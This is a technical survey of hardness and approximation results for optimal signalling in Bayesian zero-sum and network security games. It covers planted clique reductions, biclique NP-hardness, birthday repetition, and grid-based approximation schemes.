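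After a given signal, a node is called conspicuous if either its probability of being vulnerable or its probability of being struck by the attacker exceeds $2/(\rho d)$. Each set of probabilities sums to 1, so at most $\rho d/2$ nodes can meet each condition, and at most $\rho d$ nodes can be conspicuous. The defender can choose $d$ of them at random, which protects each with probability at least $1/\rho$. She earns $\rho$ whenever she protects a vulnerable or a struck node, so on average she recovers at least 1 for each unit of probability on the conspicuous nodes. The attacker earns at most 1 from that same unit, so conspicuous nodes give him no net gain.

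Only the inconspicuous nodes can therefore account for his payoff. Each has a probability of at most $2/(\rho d)=300/k$, so both the belief and the attack must extend over at least $k/300$ nodes to retain their full weight. The conversion algorithm uses this fact in a few steps:

1. For each signal, it computes the attacker's equilibrium lottery by linear programming.
2. It deletes every probability above $300/k$ from the belief and from the lottery.
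3. It replaces what is left of the lottery with the attacker's best reply to the trimmed belief, subject to the same cap. This is another linear program, and its solution puts equal weight on exactly $k/300$ nodes.
4. It outputs that set of nodes, $T$.

If a scheme is worth 0.8, then $\varepsilon=0.3$. Both distributions now cover large sets, so the links of the original random graph can supply at most 0.65 of the attacker's success after each signal. The remaining 0.15 must come from planted links, so the sets $T$ overlap the hidden cliques.

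A few cliques could not account for the whole 0.15, because the posteriors average to the prior, so each clique receives a total belief of only $k/n$ over all the signals. Spreading the 0.15 over $3n/k$ cliques implies that the average clique contains at least 5% of some set $T$. At least one clique in 40 therefore contains at least a fortieth of some $T$.

Such a fragment is enough to recover the whole clique. The algorithm samples a constant multiple of $\log n$ nodes from $T$ and tries every subset of about $200\log n$ of them. Some subset will lie entirely within the clique. Every other clique member is linked to all the nodes in that subset, while an outsider is typically linked to only about half of them. Collecting the subset's common neighbours therefore yields the rest of the clique plus a few outsiders. These outsiders have too few links to the other collected nodes, so checking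 the number of links removes them. The procedure is impractical because the number of subsets is a power of $n$ with an exponent in the hundreds, but the proof requires only that the running time be polynomial.

An algorithm that always came within 0.2 of the best scheme would therefore return a scheme worth at least 0.6 on these graphs. The conversion would then recover a constant fraction of the cliques, which would contradict the planted clique conjecture.

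### Two theorems from one construction

The proof fixes only the product $\rho d$ of the penalty and the number of protected nodes, and Dughmi obtains different theorems by choosing different values for the two factors.

One choice is $d=1$ and $\rho=k/150$. The defender then has $n$ moves, and the game is explicit, meaning that its payoff matrices can be written out in full. The theorem states that, if the conjecture holds, no polynomial-time algorithm computes the attacker's best scheme in every explicit zero-sum game. The payoffs, however, range from $-k/75$ to 1. After scaling to the interval from −1 to 1, the gap of 0.3 between a good scheme and a useless one shrinks to about $22/k$, which tends to zero as the graph grows. An FPTAS could still resolve this gap in polynomial time, so the theorem rules one out. A PTAS could still exist, because it has to be fast only for a fixed accuracy.

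The other choice is $\rho=1$ and $d=k/150$. Payoffs stay between −2 and 1, so the gap remains constant and the conjecture rules out approximation to within some fixed amount. But the defender has an enormous number of moves. With a million nodes and $k=600$, she protects four nodes and can choose them in about $4\times10^{22}$ ways. The game is implicit, meaning the input lists the graph, $d$ and $\rho$ instead of the matrices. Computing its equilibria is still easy, because $n$ coverage numbers summarize any lottery over her moves. The theorem left open whether a game with fully listed payoffs could have a constant gap.

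### A constant gap in an explicit game

Bhaskar and colleagues settled this question two years after Dughmi's paper first appeared. They proved that the signalling problem for explicit zero-sum games has no PTAS if the planted clique conjecture holds.

The network security game could not have yielded this result. With $d=1$, the penalty has to force the attacker to spread over more than about $\log n$ nodes, since smaller dense groups arise by chance. That requires a penalty of at least order $\log n$, so the gap shrinks like $1/\log n$ once payoffs are scaled to a fixed range. A better proof could not give a constant gap, because the PTAS that Bhaskar and colleagues give for extended security games covers the $d=1$ game with payoffs scaled this way.

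Their game keeps the graph and drops the protection of nodes. The state of nature is a node, and the row player, who takes the attacker's place, picks a node. The column player has three kinds of move:

- One move gives the row player 1 if his node is linked to $\theta$, and 0 otherwise.
- A large family of moves gives him a payoff that depends only on the node he picks. For each move, a random draw made when the game is built assigns each node −18 with probability 3/80 and 2 otherwise.
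- A second family works in the same way but depends only on $\theta$.

The average entry in the random families is 2 − 20 × 3/80 = 1.25. If the row player and the belief both spread evenly over a large set of nodes, every random move gives him more than 1, so the column player prefers the move based on links, with which she never loses more than 1. If either distribution is concentrated, she has a better move. The families are so large that, for any set of up to $100{,}000\log n$ nodes, some move assigns −18 to all of them. Once more than a tenth of the probability lies on such a set, this move makes the row player's expected payoff negative, since 0.1 × −18 + 0.9 × 2 = 0. The random moves thus serve the same purpose as the penalty while payoffs stay between −20 and 20. Feder, Nazerzadeh and Saberi had used the same method in 2007 to construct games in which no equilibrium concentrates on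 a few moves.

This device can enforce only limited spreading. The chance that a random move assigns −18 to every node in a set of $s$ nodes is $(3/80)^s$, so the number of moves must grow roughly like $(80/3)^s$, which is polynomial in $n$ only if $s$ is at most a constant multiple of $\log n$. Dughmi's recovery procedure needed fragments comparable in size to a whole clique, so Bhaskar and colleagues had to strengthen it to rebuild a clique from a fragment of about $1000\log n$ nodes. The stronger procedure also allows a slightly weaker assumption, that the hidden cliques are of larger order than $\log n$, where Dughmi required $\log^2 n$.

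They plant $5n/k$ cliques, which leave less than 1% of the nodes uncovered, so announcing the clique that contains $\theta$ gives the row player at least 0.99. Conversely, they extract cliques from any scheme worth at least 0.97. For each sufficiently valuable signal, they collect every node linked to $\theta$ with probability at least about 0.81 under the posterior. Links from the original random graph alone could account for an average probability of less than 0.6, so at least 1/39 of the planted cliques each supply at least 1/40 of some collected set.

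| | Opponent's moves | Payoffs | Gap after scaling to [−1, 1] | What the conjecture excludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dughmi, $d=1$ | $n$ | $-k/75$ to 1 | About $22/k$ | An FPTAS |
| Dughmi, $\rho=1$ | More than any polynomial in $n$ | −2 to 1 | About 0.15 | A PTAS for implicit games |
| Bhaskar and colleagues | A fixed power of $n$ | −20 to 20 | 0.001 | A PTAS for explicit games |

The last gap is constant but tiny. The theorem excludes a fast algorithm that always comes within 0.001 of the best payoff, but does not exclude one that always comes within 0.01. The "fixed power" is also extreme. The constants in the proof make the number of columns $n$ to a power above 300,000, so no one could write out such a game even for a graph of two nodes. These constants were chosen for convenience, with no attempt to reduce them. Still, the result concerns how running time grows in principle and does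 not provide an estimate for a game that an analyst would actually face.

### Where the conjecture stands

All three results depend on the planted clique conjecture, which has stronger and weaker versions. Havlicek, Docter and Khot (2026), in *Planted Cliques and Quantum Symmetry-Adapted Measurements*, state a common version for cliques of about $n^{1/2-\varepsilon}$ nodes. It says that, for every fixed $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1/2, no polynomial-time algorithm can even distinguish a graph with such a clique from a purely random one appreciably better than by guessing. Dughmi's version assumes less, since recovering the clique has to be hard for only one choice of its size $k$ as a function of $n$.

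Recent algorithms have made progress on cliques above this range, but not within it. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques*, from September 2026, gives a method that finds cliques of about $0.332\sqrt n$ nodes in roughly $n^{2.37}$ steps, compared with $n^3$ for the best earlier method. For cliques of $0.076\sqrt n$ nodes, the exponent falls from 5 to about 4.2. Each further halving of the clique size still raises the exponent by about 1, so no fixed exponent is enough if the clique keeps shrinking relative to $\sqrt n$ as $n$ grows.

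No single example can test the conjecture, because it concerns only what happens as $n$ grows. The clique used as an example above, 600 nodes among a million, has size $0.6\sqrt n$. If the guarantee already holds at that size, the new method would find the clique in about $10^{14}$ steps, which is feasible, but this would not contradict the conjecture.

The proofs that support the conjecture rule out certain random searches, algorithms that use only statistical averages of the input, and tests based on low-degree polynomials. The proofs for the sum-of-squares method, a hierarchy of increasingly powerful convex relaxations, leave a small gap at clique sizes just below the order of $\sqrt n$. Havlicek and colleagues know of no efficient quantum algorithm for detecting the clique from an ordinary copy of the graph, but they point out that the classical impossibility proofs do not automatically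 extend to quantum algorithms.

A full proof of the conjecture is unlikely soon because it would also prove that P differs from NP. If P equalled NP, a fast algorithm could find any hidden clique. *Average-Case Hardness of Binary-Encoded Clique in Proof and Communication Complexity* (2026) gives this kind of obstacle as the reason researchers study clique problems in restricted models of computation. AI results in 2026 have not removed the obstacle. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) describes how OpenAI released solutions to 372 major open problems in October, none of which brought P versus NP closer to being settled. In early December, Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) still advised readers not to expect AI to settle the question soon.

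A refutation of the planted clique conjecture is easier to imagine than a proof, since one efficient algorithm would be enough. The exponential time hypothesis was refuted after 27 years, which is a reason to be a little less confident in unproved hardness assumptions, although Bhaskar and colleagues knew of no reduction between that hypothesis and the planted clique conjecture.

### What random instances can establish

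The worst-case instances behind an NP-hardness proof may be rare and contrived. Under the planted clique conjecture, hard signalling problems can be drawn at random, and no fast algorithm solves them with a probability that stays above a fixed constant as they grow. An engineer therefore could not settle for a fast algorithm that works on half of these networks.

However, this construction differs from a real computer network. It links half of all pairs of nodes and hides thousands of cliques among them, while a real network has far fewer links and an administrator who usually knows how its parts fit together. The scheme worth 0.8 is hard to find only for someone who sees nothing but the finished graph. Whoever planted the cliques could write it down immediately, and a principal who knows the subnets of a company's network may be closer to that position.

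A fast algorithm for planted cliques would remove this evidence that good signals are hard to find, but it would not provide a method for finding them, because the reductions run only from cliques to signals. Dughmi's paper left open whether the more conventional assumption that P differs from NP is enough to prove the signalling problem hard.

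## Hardness proofs from standard worst-case assumptions

Bhaskar and colleagues proved that there is no FPTAS for network security games unless P = NP. Rubinstein, working independently on zero-sum games in general, proved under the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) that achieving even some fixed additive error takes quasi-polynomial time. The ETH has since turned out to be false, but a slightly weaker version of Rubinstein's theorem holds under another assumption.

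### Bounding every scheme at once

A signalling scheme is an awkward object for a proof, because its posteriors have to average to the prior. Bhaskar and colleagues avoid this constraint with linear programming duality. In the principal's problem, a scheme gives weight $\alpha_x$ to each possible belief $x$:

$$\max_{\alpha\ge 0}\ \sum_x \alpha_x\,\mathrm{val}(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_x \alpha_x\,x=\lambda.$$

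This program has infinitely many unknowns, but its dual has only one, $w_\theta$, for each state of nature:

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_\theta w_\theta\lambda_\theta\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_\theta w_\theta x_\theta\ge \mathrm{val}(x)\ \text{ for every belief } x.$$

The numbers $w_\theta$ define a linear function of the belief, and the constraints require this function to be at least $\mathrm{val}$ everywhere. The function's value at the prior is then an upper bound on every scheme's payoff, because the payoff is an average of $\mathrm{val}$ over the posteriors, and the same average of the linear function equals its value at the prior. The lowest such bound equals the payoff of the best scheme.

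In the prosecutor's example, the best choice is $w=2$ for guilt and $w=0$ for innocence. The function is then twice the probability of guilt, which is never below the prosecutor's payoff and equals 2/3 at the prior of 1/3. In the network of two cliques, the best choice is $w=1/2$ for all eight nodes. This choice satisfies the dual constraints because, as argued earlier, no belief is worth more than 1/2 to the attacker.

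Checking a proposed $w$ means deciding whether $\mathrm{val}$ exceeds the linear function at any belief, which Bhaskar and colleagues call the dual signalling problem. If every $w_\theta$ equals the same number $\eta$, this becomes the threshold problem, which asks whether any belief is worth more than $\eta$ to the attacker. The prior no longer matters. Given a tolerance $\varepsilon$, an algorithm must answer yes if some belief is worth at least $\eta+\varepsilon$, and no if every belief is worth less than $\eta-\varepsilon$. If it answers yes, it must also supply a belief worth at least $\eta-\varepsilon$.

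### From signalling back to the threshold problem

Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver proved that checking the constraints of a linear program and optimizing over them are equally hard, up to polynomial factors. Researchers usually use this result to turn a fast checking procedure into a fast optimization algorithm. Bhaskar and colleagues also use it in reverse. They show that a sufficiently accurate signalling algorithm would solve the threshold problem, so if the threshold problem is NP-hard, signalling is too.

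Searching directly for the best belief is difficult because $\mathrm{val}$ can have many separate peaks. In the network of two cliques, $\mathrm{val}$ reaches 1/2 whenever the belief is split equally between two nodes of the same clique. Halfway between two such peaks, where the belief is uniform over the whole clique, $\mathrm{val}$ falls to 1/4.

Let $\mathrm{opt}(\lambda)$ be the payoff of the best scheme when the prior is $\lambda$. This function is the concave envelope of $\mathrm{val}$, so every local maximum is global. Its maximum over all priors equals the maximum of $\mathrm{val}$ over all beliefs, because a principal whose prior maximizes $\mathrm{val}$ can achieve that value by revealing nothing, and no average of values can exceed the largest of them.

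The ellipsoid method can find the maximum of a concave function. It maintains an ellipsoid around the region where the maximum could still lie, evaluates the function to cut away part of that region, and draws a smaller ellipsoid around the rest. Here, each evaluation of $\mathrm{opt}$ is a call to the hypothetical signalling algorithm with a new prior. After polynomially many calls, the method finds a prior where $\mathrm{opt}$ is nearly as large as possible. If the scheme for that prior is worth at least $\eta$, at least one of its posteriors must be too, and the answer to the threshold problem is yes. Otherwise the answer is no.

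Errors grow during the argument, so solving the threshold problem with tolerance $\varepsilon$ requires a signalling algorithm accurate to within $\varepsilon/q(M)$, where $q$ is a polynomial and $M$ is the number of states. An FPTAS can provide this accuracy in polynomial time, but a PTAS may not. The argument can therefore show hardness for an FPTAS but not for a PTAS. Bhaskar and colleagues conjecture that the error growth could be reduced to a constant factor, which would extend the argument to a PTAS.

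The ellipsoid method also generates the priors, so the theorem covers network security games with arbitrary priors. Dughmi drew the vulnerable node uniformly at random, and the theorem does not show that this uniform case alone is NP-hard.

### Bicliques in the network security game

Two groups of nodes form a biclique if every node in one group is linked to every node in the other. In a bipartite graph, the nodes form two sides, with links only between them. The balanced complete bipartite subgraph problem is to decide, given a bipartite graph and a number $r$, whether some $r$ nodes on one side and $r$ on the other form a biclique. This problem is NP-hard when $r$ is part of the input. For example, if the sides are the servers and laptops in an office and $r=3$, the task is to decide whether some three servers all connect to the same three laptops.

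Bhaskar and colleagues use the graph itself as the network in a game where the defender protects one node. If it has $n$ nodes, they set

$$\varepsilon=\frac{1}{2n^8},\qquad \rho=2rn\varepsilon,\qquad \eta=1-(2n+1)\varepsilon.$$

Suppose first that the graph contains an $r\times r$ biclique. Under the belief that the flaw is uniformly distributed over one side of the biclique, the attacker can strike a node chosen uniformly at random from the other side. He then always hits a neighbour of the vulnerable node. Each node in the biclique has a load of $1/r$, so the defender can reduce the attacker's payoff by at most $\rho/r$. The belief is therefore worth at least $1-\rho/r=1-2n\varepsilon=\eta+\varepsilon$, and the answer to the threshold problem is yes.

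Conversely, suppose that some belief is worth at least $\eta-\varepsilon=1-(2n+2)\varepsilon$. The attacker's chance of missing and his expected penalty can then add up to at most $(2n+2)\varepsilon$, which is about $1/n^7$. The biclique can be recovered from the belief and the attacker's equilibrium lottery:

1. Drop every node whose probability is below $1/n^3$, separately in the belief and in the lottery. Each loses less than $1/n^2$ of its total weight. Call the nodes that remain in the belief the suspects and those that remain in the lottery the launch points.
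2. Every suspect must be linked to every launch point. A single missing link would make the attack fail with probability at least $1/n^3\times 1/n^3=1/n^6$, which is too much.
3. Since links run only between the two sides of the graph, all the suspects are on one side and all the launch points on the other.
4. The limit on the penalty implies that no node has a load above $(1+1/n)/r$. The suspects hold more than $1-1/n^2$ of the belief, so there must be more than $r(1-1/n)$ of them. This number is at least $r-1$, so there are at least $r$ suspects. The same calculation gives at least $r$ launch points.

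With ten nodes and $r=3$, for example, $\rho$ is $3\times10^{-7}$. A 3 × 3 biclique gives the attacker $1-10^{-7}$. A 2 × 3 biclique gives only $1-1.5\times10^{-7}$, because two suspects must each carry half the belief. The threshold, $1-1.05\times10^{-7}$, lies between these values.

Dughmi's proof needed a large penalty to keep the attacker away from small dense groups. Here the penalty can be tiny, because it only has to show whether the biclique is large enough. The reduction shows that the threshold problem has no FPTAS unless P equals NP, and the ellipsoid argument extends this to signalling in network security games. The result also holds for correlated equilibria, in which the players may follow recommendations from a shared random device, because in zero-sum games these give the same payoffs as Nash equilibria.

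The theorem has little bearing on the accuracy an analyst would want. With 1,000 nodes, $\varepsilon$ is $5\times10^{-25}$, and the signalling algorithm would have to be even more precise. For any fixed accuracy, the PTAS for extended security games runs in polynomial time on this game when $\rho$ stays bounded.

Approximating the best scheme can be NP-hard even with a large fixed error if the principal cares about what the players do, and not only about their payoffs. Bhaskar and colleagues construct a zero-sum game in which the principal gets 1 if the column player makes one particular safe move and 0 otherwise. They prove that it is NP-hard to tell whether the best scheme is worth 0 or at least 1/2. The reduction is from deciding whether some half of a graph's nodes touches every link. If such a half exists, the principal announces whether $\theta$ belongs to it, and the safe move is a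 best reply after one of the two announcements. Otherwise, no signal makes the safe move a best reply. The proof requires exact equilibria because the safe move at best ties with other moves. If the players may fall slightly short of their best replies, a quasi-polynomial algorithm can come close to the optimum.

### Checking an assignment in pieces

When the principal cares only about one player's payoff, the known quasi-polynomial algorithm makes NP-hardness unlikely at any fixed additive error. Ruling out a polynomial-time algorithm therefore requires a more precise assumption. Rubinstein used the ETH to prove that, for some constant $\varepsilon>0$, finding a scheme within $\varepsilon$ of the best in a zero-sum game with payoffs between −1 and 1 takes time $N^{\tilde\Omega(\log N)}$, where $N$ is the size of the game and the tilde hides smaller logarithmic factors in the exponent. This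 nearly matches the running time of the known algorithm.

The proof starts with $n$ variables and a list of constraints, each involving two of the variables. The PCP theorem converts a 3-SAT formula into such a list, with $n$ only slightly larger than the formula's size. If the formula is satisfiable, some assignment meets every constraint. Otherwise, every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction $\eta$ of the constraints.

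If each move were a complete assignment, the game would have about $2^n$ moves, too many for the reduction to be useful. Rubinstein instead divides the variables into about $\sqrt n$ groups of about $\sqrt n$ variables each. The two players, Alice and Bob, each choose a group and assign values to its variables. If each variable appears in $d$ constraints, there are $dn/2$ constraints and about $n/2$ pairs of groups, so a typical pair has about $d$ constraints between its groups. Comparing two partial assignments therefore reveals a violation with constant probability when no good complete assignment exists.

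Researchers call this technique "birthday repetition", after the fact that a group needs surprisingly few people before two of them are likely to share a birthday. With two separate groups of 19 people, there is about a 63% chance that someone in one group shares a birthday with someone in the other.

Partial assignments keep the number of moves $N$ down to about $2^{c\sqrt n}$ for some constant $c$. So $\log N$ is proportional to $\sqrt n$, and $N^{\log N}$ is roughly $2^n$, up to a constant factor in the exponent. If the constraint problem takes nearly exponential time, the signalling problem must take quasi-polynomial time in $N$.

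The reduction still has to make the principal's problem computationally hard. Linear programming solves the game once a signal is public, so a good signal has to contain a complete satisfying assignment. If different signals could contain different fragments of an assignment, those fragments might be inconsistent with one another.

Rubinstein therefore makes a partial assignment part of the state of nature. Nature picks a random group and random values for its variables. These values rarely belong to a satisfying assignment, so the principal announces a shift, which is a list of amounts to add to the values in every group. The shift makes nature's values agree with a satisfying assignment. The principal also announces values for all the other groups, without revealing which group nature picked. Each possible shift has a secret bit, and a player gains by naming a shift with its correct bit.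 The principal reveals only the bit for the announced shift, so both players use that shift. In another part of the game, each player tries to guess which half of the groups contains the group the other chose, which forces both to choose groups almost uniformly.

Apart from these two devices, Alice's payoff is

$$\delta\,\tau_{A}-\delta^2\,\tau_{B}+\delta^3\,\tau_{AB}.$$

Here $\delta$ is a small constant. The indicator $\tau_A$ is 1 if Alice's values satisfy the relevant constraints when combined with nature's, and 0 otherwise. Similarly, $\tau_B$ compares Bob's values with nature's, and $\tau_{AB}$ compares the two players' values with each other. Bob would like to contradict Alice, but he cares more about agreeing with nature, because $\delta^2$ is much larger than $\delta^3$. He doesn't know which group nature picked, so he cannot contradict Alice without risking disagreement with nature.

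If a satisfying assignment exists, Alice can guarantee a payoff of $\delta-\delta^2+\delta^3$. If none exists, Bob can copy the distribution of Alice's moves. He then agrees with nature almost as often as she does, and their values contradict each other with a probability proportional to $\eta$. This reduces Alice's payoff by a constant fraction of $\delta^3$. The gap is constant but probably very small, since $\delta^3$ is one millionth when $\delta=0.01$.

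The players in these games compare lists of values instead of attacking and protecting nodes, so the games are not network security games. The network security game with one protected node has a PTAS, which rules out a similar theorem for that game when payoffs are scaled to a fixed range.

### What remains without the exponential time hypothesis

Rubinstein's reduction is still sound, but the lower bound needs a different assumption. An algorithm that achieved the critical error in time $N^{(\log N)^{1-c}}$, for some fixed $c>0$, would solve 3-SAT for formulas of size $s$ in time about $2^{s^{1-c/2}}$. The Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Brunner and colleagues recommend in place of the ETH, rules this out because the exponent absorbs the extra logarithmic factors from the PCP theorem. The quasi-polynomial lower bound therefore still holds, with a small loss.

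An even weaker assumption rules out a PTAS. A polynomial-time algorithm for the game would solve 3-SAT in time $2^{\sqrt s}$, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, far faster than the new algorithms.

Bhaskar and colleagues came close to a simpler proof of the same kind. Braverman, Ko and Weinstein had shown under the ETH that finding an approximate equilibrium with nearly the highest total payoff takes quasi-polynomial time in ordinary two-player games. Bhaskar and colleagues let the belief in a signalling problem play the part of one player's mixed strategy, since both are lists of probabilities. In their construction, the value of a belief $x$ is

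$$\mathrm{val}(x)=\max_y\Bigl[\text{total payoff}(y,x)-\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\text{regret}(y,x)\Bigr],$$

where regret is the total amount that the two players could gain by deviating. A belief with a high value therefore yields an approximate equilibrium with a high total payoff. This proves, under the ETH, that the threshold problem takes quasi-polynomial time at some fixed tolerance. If the ellipsoid argument lost only a constant factor, the result would carry over to signalling.

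### Approximating a fraction of the best payoff

An algorithm could instead guarantee a fixed fraction of the best payoff, such as 99%. Rubinstein proved that this is NP-hard for some constant fraction below 1. In this reduction, each player assigns a value to a single variable instead of a group. Two variables chosen at random share a constraint with probability about $d/n$, so the payoffs that matter are of order $1/n$. The gap between satisfiable and unsatisfiable instances is also of order $1/n$, which makes it a constant fraction of the payoff. The game has only polynomially many moves, so the hardness result needs only the assumption that P differs from NP.

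Alice's payoffs in these games can be negative, which makes multiplicative guarantees suspect. Subtracting a constant that brings the best payoff close to zero can make almost any problem look hard to approximate within a multiplicative factor. Rubinstein replies that the hardness remains when the error is measured against the combined size of Alice's gains and losses, so it does not come from gains and losses cancelling out.

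Rubinstein writes that this theorem rules out an additive FPTAS, while Bhaskar and colleagues write that NP-hardness of a multiplicative PTAS does not. Bhaskar and colleagues are correct in general, since the absolute gap could be exponentially small. In Rubinstein's construction, however, the gap is of order $1/n$, so an additive FPTAS could detect it in polynomial time. The theorem therefore gives a second proof that signalling in general zero-sum games has no additive FPTAS unless P equals NP, but only the biclique reduction shows this for network security games.

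### A principal who lies

Rubinstein also considers a principal who announces one scheme and secretly uses another. The example is a mechanic who promises to report any fault found in a used car but always reports that it is in excellent condition. Both players interpret each signal according to the announced scheme, and the principal chooses the pair of schemes that gives Alice the highest expected payoff.

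Such a lie can give the attacker a higher payoff than any honest signal. In the network of two cliques, suppose that the principal promises to name the vulnerable node $\theta$ but always names another node in the same clique. The defender then protects the wrong node. If the attacker spreads his strikes evenly over that node's three neighbours, he hits a neighbour of $\theta$ two times in three and incurs no penalty. His average payoff is 2/3, compared with at most 1/2 under any honest public scheme.

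In general, however, finding even a roughly optimal lie is hard. Rubinstein proves that with payoffs between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to come within $1-2^{-n}$ of the best result. Any answer is within 1 of the best, so this rules out almost every useful guarantee.

The proof combines two games. With probability $2^{-n}$, the players face one of the hard games from the multiplicative theorem, with their roles reversed and an extra safe move for Bob. Otherwise they play a trivial game in which Alice gets 1 unless Bob makes the safe move. Rubinstein sets the payoff of the safe move so that Bob avoids it only if he believes he is in the hard game and has received a signal based on a satisfying assignment. If such an assignment exists, the principal promises to send that kind of signal only in the hard game but sends one every time. Bob then avoids the safe move, and Alice almost always gets 1.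 If no satisfying assignment exists, no signal can persuade Bob to avoid the safe move, and Alice gets almost nothing.

The result depends on the players continuing to believe the announcement. Rubinstein acknowledges this weakness and adds that if the game were repeated indefinitely, the players would eventually stop believing the signals, so only honest signalling would be possible. The model is therefore a poor fit for a defender who issues warnings every day, because players could detect a lie from the same record that makes a commitment credible. The proof also requires particularly trusting players. With $n=100$, Bob accepts without suspicion a signal that the announced scheme would send about once in $10^{30}$ rounds. If the hard game occurred half the time instead, the signal would be less suspicious, but the gap in the theorem would shrink to about 1/2.

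Rubinstein has other reservations. Alice doesn't know that the principal is cheating for her, so the principal must have his own reason to want her to win. The players' payoffs can also depend on which equilibrium they choose, because their strategies are in equilibrium for a game they are not playing. In the two-clique example, the attacker gets 2/3 only if he spreads his strikes evenly, although the false signal gives him no reason to prefer this to always striking the same neighbour.

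### How the assumptions compare

The table includes the planted clique result for explicit games for comparison.

| Result | Games | Assumption | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhaskar and colleagues, bicliques | Network security games with $d=1$ | P ≠ NP | An additive FPTAS |
| Bhaskar and colleagues, principal who cares about moves | Zero-sum games | P ≠ NP | Telling 0 from 1/2 in polynomial time |
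| Bhaskar and colleagues, planted cliques | Explicit zero-sum games | Planted clique conjecture | An error of 0.001 in polynomial time |
| Rubinstein, additive | Explicit zero-sum games | ETH, now the Satisfiability Hypothesis | Some fixed error in much less than $N^{\log N}$ time |
| Rubinstein, multiplicative | Zero-sum games | P ≠ NP | Some fixed fraction of the best payoff in polynomial time |
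| Rubinstein, dishonest | Zero-sum games | P ≠ NP | An error of $1-2^{-n}$ in polynomial time |

The planted clique result and Rubinstein's additive theorem both exclude a PTAS for explicit zero-sum games, but nobody knows how to derive the planted clique conjecture from the ETH or vice versa. The ETH concerned only the worst 3-SAT formulas, so it gave no reason to expect random graphs to be hard. Rubinstein regarded it as the more believable assumption for this reason. The planted clique conjecture excludes only polynomial-time algorithms, which doesn't show that 3-SAT takes nearly exponential time. Because nobody has proved that the conjecture implies the ETH, the refutation of the ETH in October 2026 did not disprove the conjecture.

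Rubinstein's theorem also shows that the quasi-polynomial algorithm is close to the best possible, which the planted clique result cannot show. However, Rubinstein's hard instances are elaborate constructions that might never arise by chance.

Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that most computer scientists believe P differs from NP. They also quote the theorist Scott Aaronson, who wrote in late November that he felt for the first time that a proof "is not far". Such a proof would make the NP-hardness results in the table unconditional. The other two results would remain conditional because they rest on stronger assumptions.

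## Approximation algorithms and where they stop

The hardness proofs do not rule out algorithms that accept a small fixed loss or take more than polynomial time. Two such algorithms exist, and both replace the infinitely many possible beliefs with a finite list. If the list contains a good substitute for every belief, linear programming can find the best scheme that uses only listed beliefs. The running time then depends mainly on how long the list has to be.

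### Searching a grid of beliefs

The PTAS of Bhaskar and colleagues applies to extended security games. If the row player makes move $i$, the column player makes move $j$ and the state is $\theta$, the row player gets

$$\bar A(i,j)+B(i,\theta)+C(j,\theta).$$

No term depends on all three at once. In the network security game the row player is the attacker, $\bar A$ holds the penalty for striking a protected node, $B$ records the links, and $C$ holds the penalty that applies when the defender has protected $\theta$. At belief $x$ the value is

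$$\mathrm{val}(x)=\max_y\Bigl\{y^{\top}Bx+\min_j\bigl[(y^{\top}\bar A)_j+(Cx)_j\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

The game is $\gamma$-Lipschitz if shifting every state's probability by at most $\delta$ changes each entry of $Cx$ by at most $\gamma\delta$. This definition places no condition on $\bar A$ or $B$, so the links can be as irregular as those of a random graph.

To reach accuracy $\varepsilon$, the algorithm lists every belief whose probabilities are all multiples of $1/s$, where $s$ is a whole number of at least $\gamma/\varepsilon$. Such a belief gives weight to at most $s$ states, so with $M$ states the list has at most about $M^{\gamma/\varepsilon}$ entries. Any belief is a weighted average of listed beliefs that round each of its probabilities up or down. With $s=2$, for example, the belief (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) is an average of (½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½) and (1, 0, 0) with weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

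Replacing a belief $x$ with these neighbours lowers the row player's payoff by at most $\varepsilon$. Suppose he keeps using his equilibrium lottery for $x$. The term $y^{\top}Bx$ is linear in the belief, so its average over the neighbours equals its value at $x$. The term with the minimum falls by at most $\gamma/s\le\varepsilon$. Adapting his lottery to each neighbour may raise his payoff and cannot lower it.

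Bhaskar and colleagues use the grid to solve the dual signalling problem. The ellipsoid method generates dual weights $w$, and for each $w$ their algorithm searches the whole list for the belief with the largest $\mathrm{val}(x)-w^{\top}x$. Each belief that violates a dual constraint helps narrow the choice of the next $w$. After polynomially many rounds, a linear program over the violating beliefs yields a scheme. Because small errors accumulate, a search with precision $\varepsilon$ gives a scheme within $5\varepsilon$ of the best. This conversion from search to scheme works for every Bayesian zero-sum game in which an algorithm can carry out the search.

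Extended security games can also be approximated more directly, with a single linear program over the whole grid. This loses only $\varepsilon$, because the principal can split each signal of an optimal scheme into signals that lead to the neighbouring grid beliefs, and the new beliefs still average to the prior.

The network of two four-node cliques, with one protected node and $\rho=1$, is an example. With $s=2$ the grid contains 36 beliefs: 8 that name a single node and 28 that are split evenly between two nodes. The 12 pairs that lie within a clique are worth 1/2 to the attacker, and all the other beliefs are worth 0. The linear program finds the optimal scheme, with payoff 1/2, by combining these 12 pairs so that they average to the uniform prior. The general guarantee for this grid is only that the payoff is within 1/2 of the optimum, which a scheme with payoff 0 would also satisfy.

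On a network of 1,000 nodes with the same $\rho$ and $d$, the grid with $s=2$ has 500,500 beliefs, and a computer could evaluate them all. An accuracy of 0.1 requires $s=10$, which gives about $3\times10^{23}$ beliefs.

### The limit set by the penalty and the number of protected nodes

Bhaskar and colleagues treat the network security game with one protected node, where the Lipschitz constant is $\rho$. With $d$ protected nodes, each of the defender's moves is a set of up to $d$ nodes, and the matching entry of $Cx$ is $-\rho$ times the probability that the set contains $\theta$. Shifting each node's probability by $\delta$ changes the set's probability by at most $d\delta$, so the entry changes by at most $\rho d\,\delta$. Some shifts reach this bound when $d$ is at most half the number of nodes, so the Lipschitz constant is then $\gamma=\rho d$.

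The algorithm only has to evaluate $\mathrm{val}$, which the linear program with $n$ coverage numbers does for any $d$, even when the defender has too many moves to list. The running time is therefore about $n^{\rho d/\varepsilon}$, which gives a PTAS whenever $\rho d$ stays below a constant.

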